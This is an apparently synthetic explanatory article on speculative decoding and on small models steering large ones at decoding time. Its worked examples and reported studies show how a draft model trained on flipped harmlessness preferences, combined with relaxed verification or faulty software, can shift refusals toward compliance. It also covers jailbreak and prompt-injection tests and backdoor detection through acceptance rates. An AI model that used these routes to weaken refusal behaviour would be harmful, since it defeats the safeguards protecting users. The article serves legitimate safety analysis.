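# How small language models steer large ones at decoding time, and which model controls the output

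## How two models can share the choice of each word

A large language model writes text one short piece at a time, and a second, much smaller model can help choose each piece. The best-known form is speculative decoding, which is used to generate text faster. The small model guesses the next few words, and the large model checks the guesses. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google uses it in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, and in its Gemma 4 models. Common serving software such as vLLM and SGLang includes it.

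Other researchers pair the models to change what the large one writes. They train the small model to refuse harmful requests, follow instructions or suit a single user, then combine the two at decoding time, the stage when a trained model produces text. This leaves the large model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. It costs much less than retraining the large model, and some versions work even when the owner keeps the weights private. It also raises a safety question, because a small model trained differently might make the large one less careful instead of more careful. How much the small model can shift the large one's behavior in either direction depends mostly on the rule that combines them.

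### Tokens, logits and temperature

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given the text so far, a model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one. If the vocabulary held only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7, so adding to logits amounts to multiplying probabilities. Several methods for steering a large model rely on this.

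The temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax, sharpening the distribution when it is below 1 and flattening it when it is above 1. In the two-token example, a temperature of 0.5 moves the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, and a temperature of 2 moves them to 0.62 and 0.38. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of generation methods by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), explains that a temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. As the temperature falls towards 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

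At any temperature above 0, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on all the text before it.

### Why a large model writes slowly

A model has to run 500 times to generate an answer of 500 tokens, and each run must wait for the previous one to finish. In each run, the chip fetches the model's weights from memory but uses them for only one token, which leaves its arithmetic units mostly idle (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). The bottleneck is memory traffic, and hardware trends have made it worse. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips (for 64-bit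 numbers) rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

All the tokens of a prompt are known in advance, so the model can process them in parallel and reuse each weight many times. A large model can therefore score existing text far faster than it can write the same amount.

Small models generate each token faster partly because they have fewer weights to fetch. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) measured 14.1 milliseconds per token for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, and 1.8 milliseconds for a 4-billion-parameter model they designed to run quickly on the same hardware.

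### The draft-and-verify loop

Speculative decoding uses these facts by having a small model, called the draft model, generate text and the large model, called the target model, process it. Two groups developed the method independently: Chen and colleagues at DeepMind, and Leviathan, Kalman and Matias at Google Research, in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022). One round goes as follows.

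1. The draft model writes K tokens in the ordinary way, one after another. K is usually a handful.
2. The target model scores all K tokens in a single pass. The pass gives the target's next-token distribution at each drafted position, and at the position just after the draft.
3. A verification rule goes through the drafted tokens from left to right and keeps or rejects each one. At the first rejection it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token.
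4. If every drafted token survives, the program draws one extra token from the target's distribution at the position after the draft.

Each pass of the target therefore yields at least one token and at most K + 1. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, generating a 38-token sentence took 9 passes of the target. Chen and colleagues, with K set to 4, cut Chinchilla's time per token from 14.1 milliseconds to 7.52 on a news-summarising task and to 5.73 on a programming task. Chinchilla's scores on both tasks stayed about the same.

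The small model in this loop writes most of the text that reaches the user, but the verification rule determines whether it influences the content. Zhang and colleagues describe such a rule by the probability of keeping each drafted token and the distribution from which a replacement is drawn. Exact verification sets these so that the output has the target model's distribution whatever the draft model proposes. Both founding papers use an exact rule. Relaxed verification keeps more drafted tokens to gain speed, which lets the output depart from the target's distribution. *Beyond the Target* (2026) departs from it deliberately, aiming to use the draft's answer when the two models disagree and the draft's is better.

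The acceptance rate is the share of drafted tokens that the rule keeps, and it largely determines how much time the loop saves. Let q(x) be the target's probability for token x and p(x) the draft's. *SpecTr* (Sun, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) shows that under the standard exact rule, the chance of keeping a token equals the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum over all tokens of the smaller of p(x) and q(x). Identical models have an overlap of 1. Chen and colleagues also use q for the target, but Leviathan and colleagues use p for the target and q for the draft.

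### Two meanings of "aligned"

Papers on this subject use the word "aligned" for two unrelated properties. In most writing about AI safety, an aligned model is trained to give answers that people prefer, or to refuse harmful requests, which is more clearly called "preference-aligned". In much of the literature on speculative decoding, an aligned draft model is one that predicts the target model well, and "distribution-matched" is a better term. *DistillSpec* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) calls a draft "well-aligned" when its token probabilities are close to the target's, and uses "misalignment" for the distance between the two distributions. Misalignment in this sense makes the system slow. From here on, "misaligned draft" is used only in the safety sense, for a draft model trained towards harmful or dispreferred answers.

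A draft model can stop matching its target when the target changes. In *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) took a draft model trained for the general model Qwen2.5-7B and paired it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised for mathematics. The new target kept far fewer drafted tokens in a row. Because verification in their system is exact, the mismatch only slows generation.

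Preference training can make a draft model more aligned in the safety sense but worse at predicting its target. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter draft model on human preferences and left its 6.7-billion-parameter target unchanged. The acceptance rate under the standard verification rule fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

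"Partially aligned" is even more ambiguous. It can describe a pair in which only one model is preference-aligned. Li and colleagues study a preference-aligned draft with an unaligned target. The reverse case, in which the target refuses harmful requests and the draft complies with them, raises quite different concerns. The phrase can also describe a draft whose preference training covers only one task. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, because such a draft may do badly on other tasks.

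### Three ways in for a small model

A small model can take part by proposing tokens, as in speculative decoding. The target model or the verification rule then determines whether each proposed token is accepted.

A small model can also reweight the target's probabilities instead of proposing tokens. The models run side by side on the same text, a formula merges their scores into one distribution, and the program draws the next token from it. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced proxy-tuning, which does this with three models: the large one, a small tuned one, and the same small one before tuning. The method needs the large model's logits but not its weights. In its basic form, all the models must share a vocabulary because the formula adds their scores for each token.

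Finally, a small model can write some tokens itself. It may write the opening of the answer and leave the rest to the large model, or a routing rule may decide at every step which model writes the next token. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) distinguishes these methods from draft-and-verify methods, because a router can use one model's token without the other model checking it. The large model has to continue from whatever the small one wrote.

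Real systems combine these methods. In *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026), a router picks the model that writes each token and adds its own logits to that model's, so it both assigns the writing and reweights the result. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) combines reweighting with proposing. Its method normally needs one pass of the large model and two of small ones for every token, which is slower than running the large model alone. To speed it up, the researchers had the small tuned model draft tokens and then verified the drafts against the merged distribution, for a speedup of nearly 2.5 times. The small tuned model therefore both drafts tokens and helps set the distribution they are checked against, but only the second role affects what the user reads.

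### The tilted distribution

Most reweighting methods use the same formula or a close variant. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) spells out the identity behind it: a tuned model's logits equal the untuned model's logits plus the difference that tuning made. For a large model that nobody has tuned, this difference is unknown. The methods therefore take the difference from a small model, whose tuned and untuned versions are easy to obtain, and assume that tuning the large model would produce roughly the same one.

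Write p⁺(x) for the small tuned model's probability of token x and p⁻(x) for that of the small untuned model. Adding the difference of their logits to the target's logits multiplies the target's probabilities by a ratio:

t(x) = (1/Z) · q(x) · p⁺(x) / p⁻(x)

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The result t is called the tilted distribution, after terms such as "reward-tilted distribution" in *FestDPO* (2026). If tuning made a token three times as likely in the small model, its weight in the large model triples before the rescaling by Z, while tokens whose probability didn't change with tuning keep their weight.

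This could pass for a convenient trick, but the tilted distribution is also the exact solution to a standard problem in preference training. Developers who train a model on human preferences usually want high reward, where the reward is a score for how good an answer is, and they also want the model to stay close to the one they started from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the usual form of the problem. For a single token, with the target q as the starting model, it is to find the distribution π that maximises

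J(π) = (average of r(x) under π) − β · KL(π‖q)

Here r(x) is the reward for token x, and the positive number β sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖q), measures how far π has moved from q, and is the average of log(π(x)/q(x)) under π. It is zero when π and q are the same and positive otherwise.

Now let the small pair supply the reward, by setting r(x) = β · log(p⁺(x)/p⁻(x)). Tokens that tuning made more likely earn a positive reward and tokens it made less likely earn a negative one. Taking logarithms in the definition of t and rearranging gives

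r(x) = β · log(t(x)/q(x)) + β · log Z

Put this into J(π). The terms in log q(x) cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖t)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals t. So the tilted distribution t is the unique solution to the problem of maximising this reward while staying close to the target.

The log-ratio is a justified choice of reward because, when the same argument starts from the small untuned model, the solution is the small tuned model itself. Mitchell and colleagues therefore treat the log-ratio as the reward implicit in the small model's training and apply it to a larger model. This works for any tuned model, including one whose developers never wrote down a reward. Because the argument cannot fail, it shows only that t is optimal for the reward implied by the small pair. Experiments are needed to test whether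 that reward is good and whether it suits a model many times larger.

Preference training scores whole answers, so the ideal tilt would multiply the probability of each whole answer by its ratio and rescale once. Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers that this rescaling requires, so Mitchell and colleagues tilt and rescale at every token instead, which they describe as an approximation. Each step solves its own one-token problem exactly but doesn't account for how the large model is likely to continue. The error disappears if the large model and the small untuned one have the same distribution, and can grow as they differ.

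Many methods raise the ratio p⁺(x)/p⁻(x) to an adjustable power α. Setting α to 0 removes the small pair's influence, 1 gives the plain tilted distribution, and larger values push harder in the direction of the small model's training. Raising α has the same effect as lowering the penalty for moving away from the target in the problem above.

### The swap test

In any of these arrangements, we can test whether the small model influences the content of the output by replacing it with a different one while keeping the target model and the combining rule fixed. If the output distribution stays the same for every possible replacement, the small model affects only the system's speed. Leviathan and colleagues claim this for exact verification, and their guarantee covers any draft model, even one that picks tokens at random.

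The test compares distributions rather than single answers, because two runs of the same system often differ by chance. Greedy decoding can hide a real difference: swapping the small model may change the merged probabilities considerably but leave the same token most likely, so the text stays the same. An experiment with two or three small models can show that the choice of small model matters, but ruling out any effect for all small models requires a proof.

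A change in the output shows that the small model has influence, but not what kind. If a model proposes a token, its influence depends on what happens to the proposal afterwards. If no other model checks the token, it goes directly into the output. A model with a veto can reject a token but doesn't thereby choose the replacement, which depends on the distribution it is drawn from. In exact verification, the target model has the veto, and the replacement rule corrects for the draft model's biases. Reweighting raises or lowers the probability of every token at once. Its effect depends on both the small pair and the target, since even a strong push from the small pair may not make a token likely if the target gives it a probability near zero.

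### Two toy settings

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to compare the rules by hand. Suppose a user has made a harmful request and the system is about to write the first token of its reply. "Sorry" begins a refusal, "Sure" begins a compliant answer, and "Well" could lead to either. The example uses the first token because Zhang and colleagues found that drafted tokens accepted early in a reply have a disproportionate effect, since they can turn the rest of it from refusal towards compliance.

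Setting A pairs a misaligned draft model with a target model that usually refuses. In Setting B, the target has had no safety training and would usually comply, and two small models, one tuned for safety and one untuned, provide the training the target lacks.

| Setting | Model | Sorry | Sure | Well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusing target, q | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A | Misaligned draft, p | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
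| B | Untuned target, q | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| B | Small untuned model, p⁻ | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | Small tuned model, p⁺ | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

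## A misaligned draft under exact verification

In Setting A, the misaligned draft model proposes the first word of the reply. Under exact verification, the reply opens with "Sorry" exactly as often as if the target had written it alone, and an even worse draft would not change this. This can be proved, but whether a real system behaves this way also depends on the software that applies the rule and on rounding errors in the hardware.

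### The rule and its proof

Suppose the draft model has proposed token x. Leviathan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues keep it with probability

min(1, q(x)/p(x))

The rule therefore always keeps a token that the target rates at least as probable as the draft does, and it thins out tokens that the draft proposes too often. If it rejects x, the program draws a replacement from the distribution

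r(x) = max(0, q(x) − p(x)) / R

where R is the sum of max(0, q(x) − p(x)) over the whole vocabulary. The replacement comes only from tokens that the draft proposes less often than the target would.

A token x can reach the output in two ways. The draft may propose it and the rule keep it, which happens with probability p(x) · min(1, q(x)/p(x)), or min(p(x), q(x)). Alternatively, the rule may reject some proposal and the program draw x as the replacement, which happens with the probability of a rejection times r(x). A rejection has probability 1 minus the sum of min(p(x), q(x)). Since q sums to one, that equals the sum of q(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), which is R. The R in the rejection probability cancels the R in r(x), leaving max(0, q(x) − p(x)). Adding the two routes gives

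P(output is x) = min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, q(x) − p(x)) = q(x)

If p(x) is larger, the two terms are q(x) and 0. If q(x) is larger, they are p(x) and q(x) − p(x). They add up to q(x) in both cases, and the argument holds for any p.

The same reasoning applies at each later position, given the text before it. After a rejection, the program must discard the rest of the draft, because the draft model wrote those tokens to follow a token that is no longer there. If every drafted token is accepted, the program samples the extra token directly from q. Every token therefore has the target's conditional distribution, so the whole answer has the target's distribution too. Leviathan and colleagues point out that temperature and similar sampling settings only change the distribution that a model samples from, so the proof still holds with q as the changed distribution.

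Sun and colleagues show that, with one drafted token to check, no rule that preserves the target's distribution can accept the token more often than this one. A system with a higher acceptance rate for the same draft and target distributions must be changing the output distribution.

### The refusal example worked through

In Setting A, q is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and p is (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) for "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well".

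| First token | Draft proposes it | Rule keeps it if proposed | Proposed and kept | Drawn as replacement | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Well | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The rule accepts a proposed "Sure" with probability 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. It rejects 60% of proposals, all of them "Sure". Every replacement is "Sorry", because that is the only token with a higher probability under the target than under the draft. The output distribution is exactly (0.70, 0.20, 0.10).

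The draft model proposed every "Sure" that reaches the user, but the output contains no more of them than the target would have produced alone. If a more ordinary draft with probabilities (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) replaces the misaligned one, the rule keeps two thirds of its "Sure" proposals, rejects only 10% of proposals overall and again replaces each rejected token with "Sorry". The output is still (0.70, 0.20, 0.10).

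### What a bad draft costs

The two drafts differ in speed. Leviathan and colleagues derive a formula for the average number of tokens per target pass, on the simplifying assumption that each drafted token has the same independent chance a of surviving:

(1 − a^(K+1)) / (1 − a)

With four drafted tokens per round, the system produces an average of 4.1 tokens per pass of the target model if each drafted token has a 90% chance of being accepted, and 1.65 if the chance is 40%. If each run of the draft model takes a twentieth as long as a run of the target, the speedups are about 3.4 and 1.4 times. Ignoring the draft model's own work, the system does about 1.2 times the arithmetic of ordinary decoding with the better draft model and about 3 times with the worse one. These figures assume that the models disagree as much throughout the answer as they do on its first word, but a real misaligned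 draft model could still predict much of an ordinary reply well.

Even a very crude draft can speed up decoding. Leviathan and colleagues used a table that predicts each token from the one before it, and got a 1.25x speedup on an 11-billion-parameter translation model with an acceptance rate of about 0.2. Drafting stops saving time when the acceptance rate falls below the ratio of the draft's running time to the target's. *Mistletoe* (2026), a paper on attacks that destroy the speedup, describes a limiting case in which each target pass yields about one token, as in ordinary decoding. The user then also waits for drafts that the system discards.

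A misaligned draft should therefore show up in the acceptance rate. *SpecGuard* (2026) proposes using this rate to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior. Recording the rate requires only a few counters, because the system already decides whether to keep each token.

### A draft trained on flipped preferences

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether a misaligned draft could make a real system less safe. All the experiments used vLLM at temperature zero, where the target puts all its probability on its most likely token. The exact rule therefore keeps a drafted token that matches this one and replaces any that doesn't. The guarantee is also stronger, since the text itself, and not only its distribution, should be the same whatever the draft.

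To make the misaligned draft, Kadadekar trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with direct preference optimization, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The 12,800 pairs came from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences about harmlessness. Kadadekar flipped the labels, so the model learned to prefer the responses that people had rejected. The target was an unmodified Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

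The wider study also covered two pairs from the Qwen2.5 family, with targets of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and drafts of 1.5 billion and 0.5 billion. The 953 prompts came from six sets:

- 100 harmful requests from AdvBench
- 120 jailbreak prompts, written for the study, which try to talk a model out of refusing
- 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias
- 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods
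- 285 questions from MMLU and 200 from ARC-Challenge, as checks on general ability

Kadadekar compared speculative decoding with the target alone on three criteria. The first was the share of outputs that matched byte for byte, with 99.5% counting as strong evidence. The second was a pair of statistical tests meant to rule out a difference of 3 percentage points or more in either direction. The third was an effect size below 0.1 on Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂ by the formula 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂. The largest difference in AdvBench refusals in the study was a fall from 79% to 78%, an h of about 0.024, in a run that changed the number format. All 4,006 outputs with the misaligned draft were byte-identical to those with the ordinary draft. A copy of the ordinary draft compressed to 4 bits per weight also gave identical outputs.

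Across the three ordinary pairs, 25 of 27 comparisons between speculative and target-only decoding passed the statistical tests. The other two were ability tests on which both systems scored the same, so the statistical test had no variation to analyze.

### Did the misaligned draft take part?

The theorem predicts identical output, and Kadadekar presents this result as a check on working software, not a discovery. But the output would also have been identical if the server had loaded the ordinary draft by mistake, so it matters whether the misaligned draft was actually different and in use.

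Running alone on AdvBench prompts, the misaligned draft refused 2% of requests, while the ordinary draft refused 93%. The target alone refused 79%, and the combined system refused 79% with either draft, so neither draft's refusal rate carried over to the output.

The evidence that the misaligned draft was in use is weaker. Kadadekar recorded how many drafted tokens vLLM accepted, but does not report the acceptance rate for the misaligned draft. A rate clearly lower than the ordinary draft's would have shown that the misaligned model was proposing tokens and that the target was rejecting some of them.

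The sample of 4,006 also covers only 953 different prompts and one target model. It consists of all 953 prompts under each of two verification settings, plus 420 safety prompts at each of five draft lengths. It is still a fair test of the software.

Kadadekar chose the 0.1 cutoff for Cohen's h after seeing the results, and acknowledges that this is a weakness. A follow-up check split the 17 AdvBench comparisons into one group for setting the cutoff and another for testing it. The check adds little, because 16 of the 17 differences were exactly zero and the only nonzero one was in the group used to set the cutoff. The cutoff hardly matters for the misaligned draft, though, since identical texts have identical scores whatever the cutoff.

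In a larger run, a 70-billion-parameter Llama target paired with an 8-billion-parameter draft refused 84% of 700 AdvBench requests. Kadadekar never ran that target alone, so the figure has no baseline. The draft was also ordinary, so the run didn't test misaligned drafts at that scale.

Half of the full prompt runs used what Kadadekar calls "typical acceptance", which showed no effect on safety either. This relaxed rule usually keeps a drafted token if the target gives it a probability above some threshold, even if the target would have chosen it less often than the draft would. At temperature zero, the target's first choice has probability 1 and every other token has probability 0, so any threshold between the two accepts only the first choice, and the relaxed rule matches the exact one. The result is therefore no evidence that typical acceptance is safe at higher temperatures, where Kadadekar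 expects the danger to be greatest. Zhang and colleagues found security losses under several other relaxed rules.

### Why the text can still differ from the target's

At temperature zero, speculative decoding should produce the same text as the target model running alone. For Kadadekar's three ordinary draft-target pairs, the outputs matched in only 2,592 of 2,859 comparisons (90.66%). Kadadekar attributes the mismatches to floating-point arithmetic.

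Computers round numbers after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A pass that checks several tokens at once may group its additions differently from a pass that produces one token. If the target's two best tokens are almost tied, this tiny difference can change which one comes first, and the text after that point may then differ too. Chen and colleagues warned of this in 2023 and claimed to preserve the target's distribution only "within hardware numerics".

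In *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference*, Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets (2026) tested the explanation by changing the precision. Their system adds a drafting module to Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that checks the module's proposals. On 1,190 prompts, the system's text matched ordinary greedy decoding 45% of the time in BF16, a 16-bit format that many systems use. The match rate rose to 87% in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, and to 100% in the 32-bit format FP32. A flaw in the verification rule would not disappear with more precise numbers. Kadadekar's main runs also used FP16 and had a similar match rate, 91%, with different models and software.

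Khan and Navin Kumar R (2026) report measurements in *Vega-Fafnir* that show the near-ties. With Qwen3-0.6B in BF16, checking four tokens at a time changed the text on 90 of 150 prompts, while running ordinary decoding twice gave identical text. They also tried two other ways of running the model, and in all 296 cases where a text first departed from the original, the target's top two logits were at most 0.375 apart. BF16 represents logits between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so the gap was at most three steps.

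These differences also occur without speculative decoding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the results of greedy decoding change with the type and number of chips and the number of requests handled at once. Decoding one token at a time is also not necessarily more accurate than checking several together. Khan and Navin Kumar R found that the top choice differed from that of a 32-bit copy of the model at 34 of 5,380 positions when decoding one token at a time, and at 24 when checking four together.

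Rounding may also explain why Kadadekar got exactly the same text with either draft, even though speculative text differed from target-only text in about one case in eleven. If vLLM checked the same number of tokens per pass with both drafts, both runs would have made the same rounding errors. Kadadekar did not test this, but an experiment by Khan and Navin Kumar R is consistent with it. They made every pass after the prompt process five positions, filling the unused ones with a dummy token. Decoding with and without drafted tokens then agreed on all 100 prompts, although both still differed from one-token decoding on 66.

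Rounding matters for safety if it turns refusals into compliance. The automatic safety score changed in 10 of the 267 pairs whose texts differed, which is 0.35% of all pairs. Rounding can therefore change a safety result, but only where the target was already close to a tie. It is also unrelated to what the draft was trained to prefer, so it gives a misaligned draft no reliable way to push the answer towards harm.

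### What the guarantee depends on

In the swap test, replacing the draft under exact verification can change which answer a user gets on a given run, but it doesn't change the probability of any answer. If the target complies with 20% of harmful requests, so does the combined system, whether the draft is misaligned or very cautious.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic and software that implements the formulas correctly. In *Correctness Forensics for Batch Speculative Decoding*, Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025) examined programs that handle several requests at once and found that two published ones, BSP and DSD, produced garbled text at competitive speeds. Even with a single request, the output of these two programs matched ordinary decoding on fewer than 4% of prompts. Some of the faults they found break the proof's assumptions.

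- The probabilities q must be the target's own for exactly the text so far. BSP left rejected tokens in the target's stored record of the text, so the target was continuing a text that the user never saw.
- The extra token after a fully accepted draft must come from the target. DSD drew it from the draft model. With the probabilities of Setting A, a misaligned draft would then write "Sure" 80% of the time at that position instead of 20%.
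- The p in the formula must be the distribution that the draft really sampled from. Suppose the misaligned draft proposes "Sure" 80% of the time but reports the target's probabilities as its own. Every ratio q(x)/p(x) is then 1, the rule keeps everything, and the output is (0.10, 0.80, 0.10).
- The rule must test one proposal per position, unless it was designed for several. Sun and colleagues show that testing several drafts in turn with the ordinary rule biases the output. In Setting A, a second independent proposal after a rejection raises the share of "Sure" from 0.20 to 0.32, and with unlimited proposals it approaches 0.50. Their own method handles several drafts without this bias.

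Comparing greedy outputs, as Kadadekar did, can expose the faults in BSP and DSD, but it would miss a draft that reports a false p or repeats its proposals. At temperature zero, every token except the target's first choice has q(x) = 0, so it fails verification no matter how often the draft proposes it or what p the draft reports. Detecting a false p or repeated proposals requires sampling at a higher temperature and comparing how often each kind of answer appears.

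Such comparisons exist for ordinary drafts. In Chen and colleagues' programming test, Chinchilla scored 45.1% alone and 47.0% with speculative decoding, over 16,400 programs sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues included exact verification as a baseline in their security study. On their scale, 0 is the draft's own score and 1 is the target's. With their Qwen and Llama pairs, exact verification scored 1.02 and 0.91 on resisting jailbreaks, and 0.92 and 0.98 on resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the text a model is given. Each test had only 200 prompts, so chance could account for much of the distance from 1. Kadadekar's evidence on a draft deliberately trained to prefer harmful answers covers only temperature zero.

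## The same kind of draft when verification is relaxed

Exact verification makes a misaligned draft model harmless by rejecting many of its tokens, but these rejections slow the system. An operator can recover some speed by accepting more drafted tokens. The output then depends partly on the draft model's training, even if nobody trained that model to be harmful.

### Why operators relax the rule

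The overlap between the draft and target models' distributions caps how many drafted tokens the exact rule can keep. In *Acceptance Is Not Speed*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe relaxed rules as attempts to lift this cap.

NVIDIA's *Pushing Latency Boundaries* describes a typical case, in which engineers attached small drafting layers to DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. During the reasoning, a drafted token is kept if it is among the target's ten most probable tokens and its probability is close enough to that of the top one. A strict rule applies to the final answer. Relaxing the rule for the reasoning raised the number of tokens per target pass from 2.82 to 3.10 and the speed by 9%. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.2% on MMLU-Pro, by far the largest of the seven tests, and rose from 62% to 66% on the coding test LiveCodeBench. All seven tests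 measured ability rather than refusals.

SGLang lets users relax verification. Its *speculative decoding* page lists acceptance thresholds that default to 1.0, and lowering them keeps more drafted tokens. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* page describes its method as lossless. Wang and colleagues had to modify vLLM's code because it offered no relaxed rule, but Zhang and colleagues list vLLM as supporting relaxed verification.

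The speed gain can also be smaller than it looks. Wang and colleagues tested five relaxed rules on 12 pairs of models. At the most relaxed settings, each target pass yielded 1.34 times as many tokens on average, but the answers were 1.54 times as long, so the average number of passes rose 10%. Relaxation worked better when the draft was a separate small model from the target's family. Qwen3-8B needed 25% fewer passes with Qwen3-0.6B as its draft, and Llama-3.1-8B needed 18% fewer with Llama-3.2-1B. These are the two main pairs in the security study by Zhang and colleagues.

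### The output of any verification rule

Let a(x) be the probability that a verification rule keeps a drafted token x, and r(x) the distribution from which the program draws replacements. As in the proof for the exact rule, x reaches the output either as an accepted proposal or as a replacement. Zhang and colleagues add the two to get the output of any rule:

P(output is x) = p(x) · a(x) + D · r(x)

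D is the probability of a rejection, which is 1 minus the sum of p(u) · a(u) over all tokens u. The exact rule chooses a and r so that p cancels and only q(x) remains. If an operator changes a or r, the result generally still depends on p.

Suppose an operator adds 0.25 to each acceptance probability, capped at 1, and leaves the replacement distribution unchanged. In Setting A, where the target's probabilities are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), this raises the chance of accepting a proposed "Sure" from 0.25 to 0.50.

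| First token | Draft proposes it | Rule keeps it if proposed | Proposed and kept | Drawn as replacement | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Well | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

"Sure" now opens 40% of replies instead of 20%, although the target is unchanged. This rule also fails the swap test, because changing the draft changes the output. The more ordinary draft from the previous section, (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), gives an output of (0.625, 0.275, 0.10). With a very cautious draft, (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), the rule keeps every proposal, so the output is the draft's own distribution, which is safer than the target's. Relaxing the rule moves the output toward the draft's preferences, whether the draft is more or less cautious than the target.

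Relaxed verification shifts the output away from the target's distribution whichever replacement distribution is used. *DIVERSED* (2026) cites a theorem by Yin and colleagues that fewer rejections necessarily mean a larger departure from the target's distribution. The single-token case shows why. The rule keeps a total probability of 1 − D, of which at most the overlap of p and q can fit under the target's distribution. The rest falls on tokens that the output now contains too often. The total variation distance, which is the probability that moves from some tokens to others, is therefore at least the acceptance rate minus the overlap. In the example, the acceptance rate is 0.60 and the overlap is 0.40, so at least 0.20 has to move, and exactly 0.20 moves from "Sorry" to "Sure".

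Tuning a system to a fixed acceptance rate is therefore risky. An operator who wants to keep 90% of drafted tokens does not need to relax verification for the ordinary draft, because its overlap with the target is already 0.90. To reach 90% with the misaligned draft, the rule would have to keep seven eighths of its "Sure" proposals, giving an output distribution of (0.20, 0.70, 0.10). The tuning would also remove the low acceptance rate that could have revealed that the draft was misaligned.

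### How much different rules let through

Zhang and colleagues attribute the additive rule to Leviathan and colleagues. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) instead describes the original proposal as a multiplicative rule, which keeps x with probability min(1, q(x)/(ℓ · p(x))), where ℓ is at most 1. With ℓ = 0.5, the output in Setting A is again (0.50, 0.40, 0.10).

The two rules differ sharply when the target gives a token very low probability. Suppose the target gave "Sure" a probability of 0.01. The factor rule could at most double that, so "Sure" would open no more than 2% of replies, because the probability of a token the draft proposes too often can never exceed q(x)/ℓ. The additive rule would let "Sure" open 21% of replies.

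*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* also analyzes rules whose output probabilities are a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. In Setting A, giving the draft a quarter of the weight would raise "Sure" to 35%. Other rules keep any drafted token whose probability under the target is above a cutoff, so the draft's probabilities determine the output among the tokens that pass. If the cutoff is a fifth of the top token's probability, or 0.14 here, both "Sorry" and "Sure" pass. The output probabilities are then the draft's probabilities for those two words, rescaled to sum to 1, and "Sure" opens 89% of replies.

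Decoding at temperature zero prevents the draft from changing the output under only some of these rules. The factor rule then rejects every token except the target's first choice, but the additive rule still has a 0.25 probability of keeping a token that the target would never choose. In Setting A, the target alone would always open with "Sorry" and the draft would always propose "Sure", so under the additive rule the combined system would open with "Sure" a quarter of the time. This helps to explain why Kadadekar found no effect at temperature zero, while Zhang and colleagues found large effects at the same temperature with different rules.

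### Security losses under six relaxed rules

Zhang and colleagues tested six relaxed rules, each at a range of settings, on the Qwen3 pair (a 0.6-billion-parameter model drafting for an 8-billion-parameter one) and the Llama pair (1 billion drafting for 8 billion). The security tests used 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 prompt-injection cases, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack succeeded. The ability tests used the 164 Python problems of HumanEval and 200 grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

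To compare tests with different scales, they measured retention, which is 0 for the draft's own score and 1 for the target's:

retention = (system's score − draft's score) / (target's score − draft's score)

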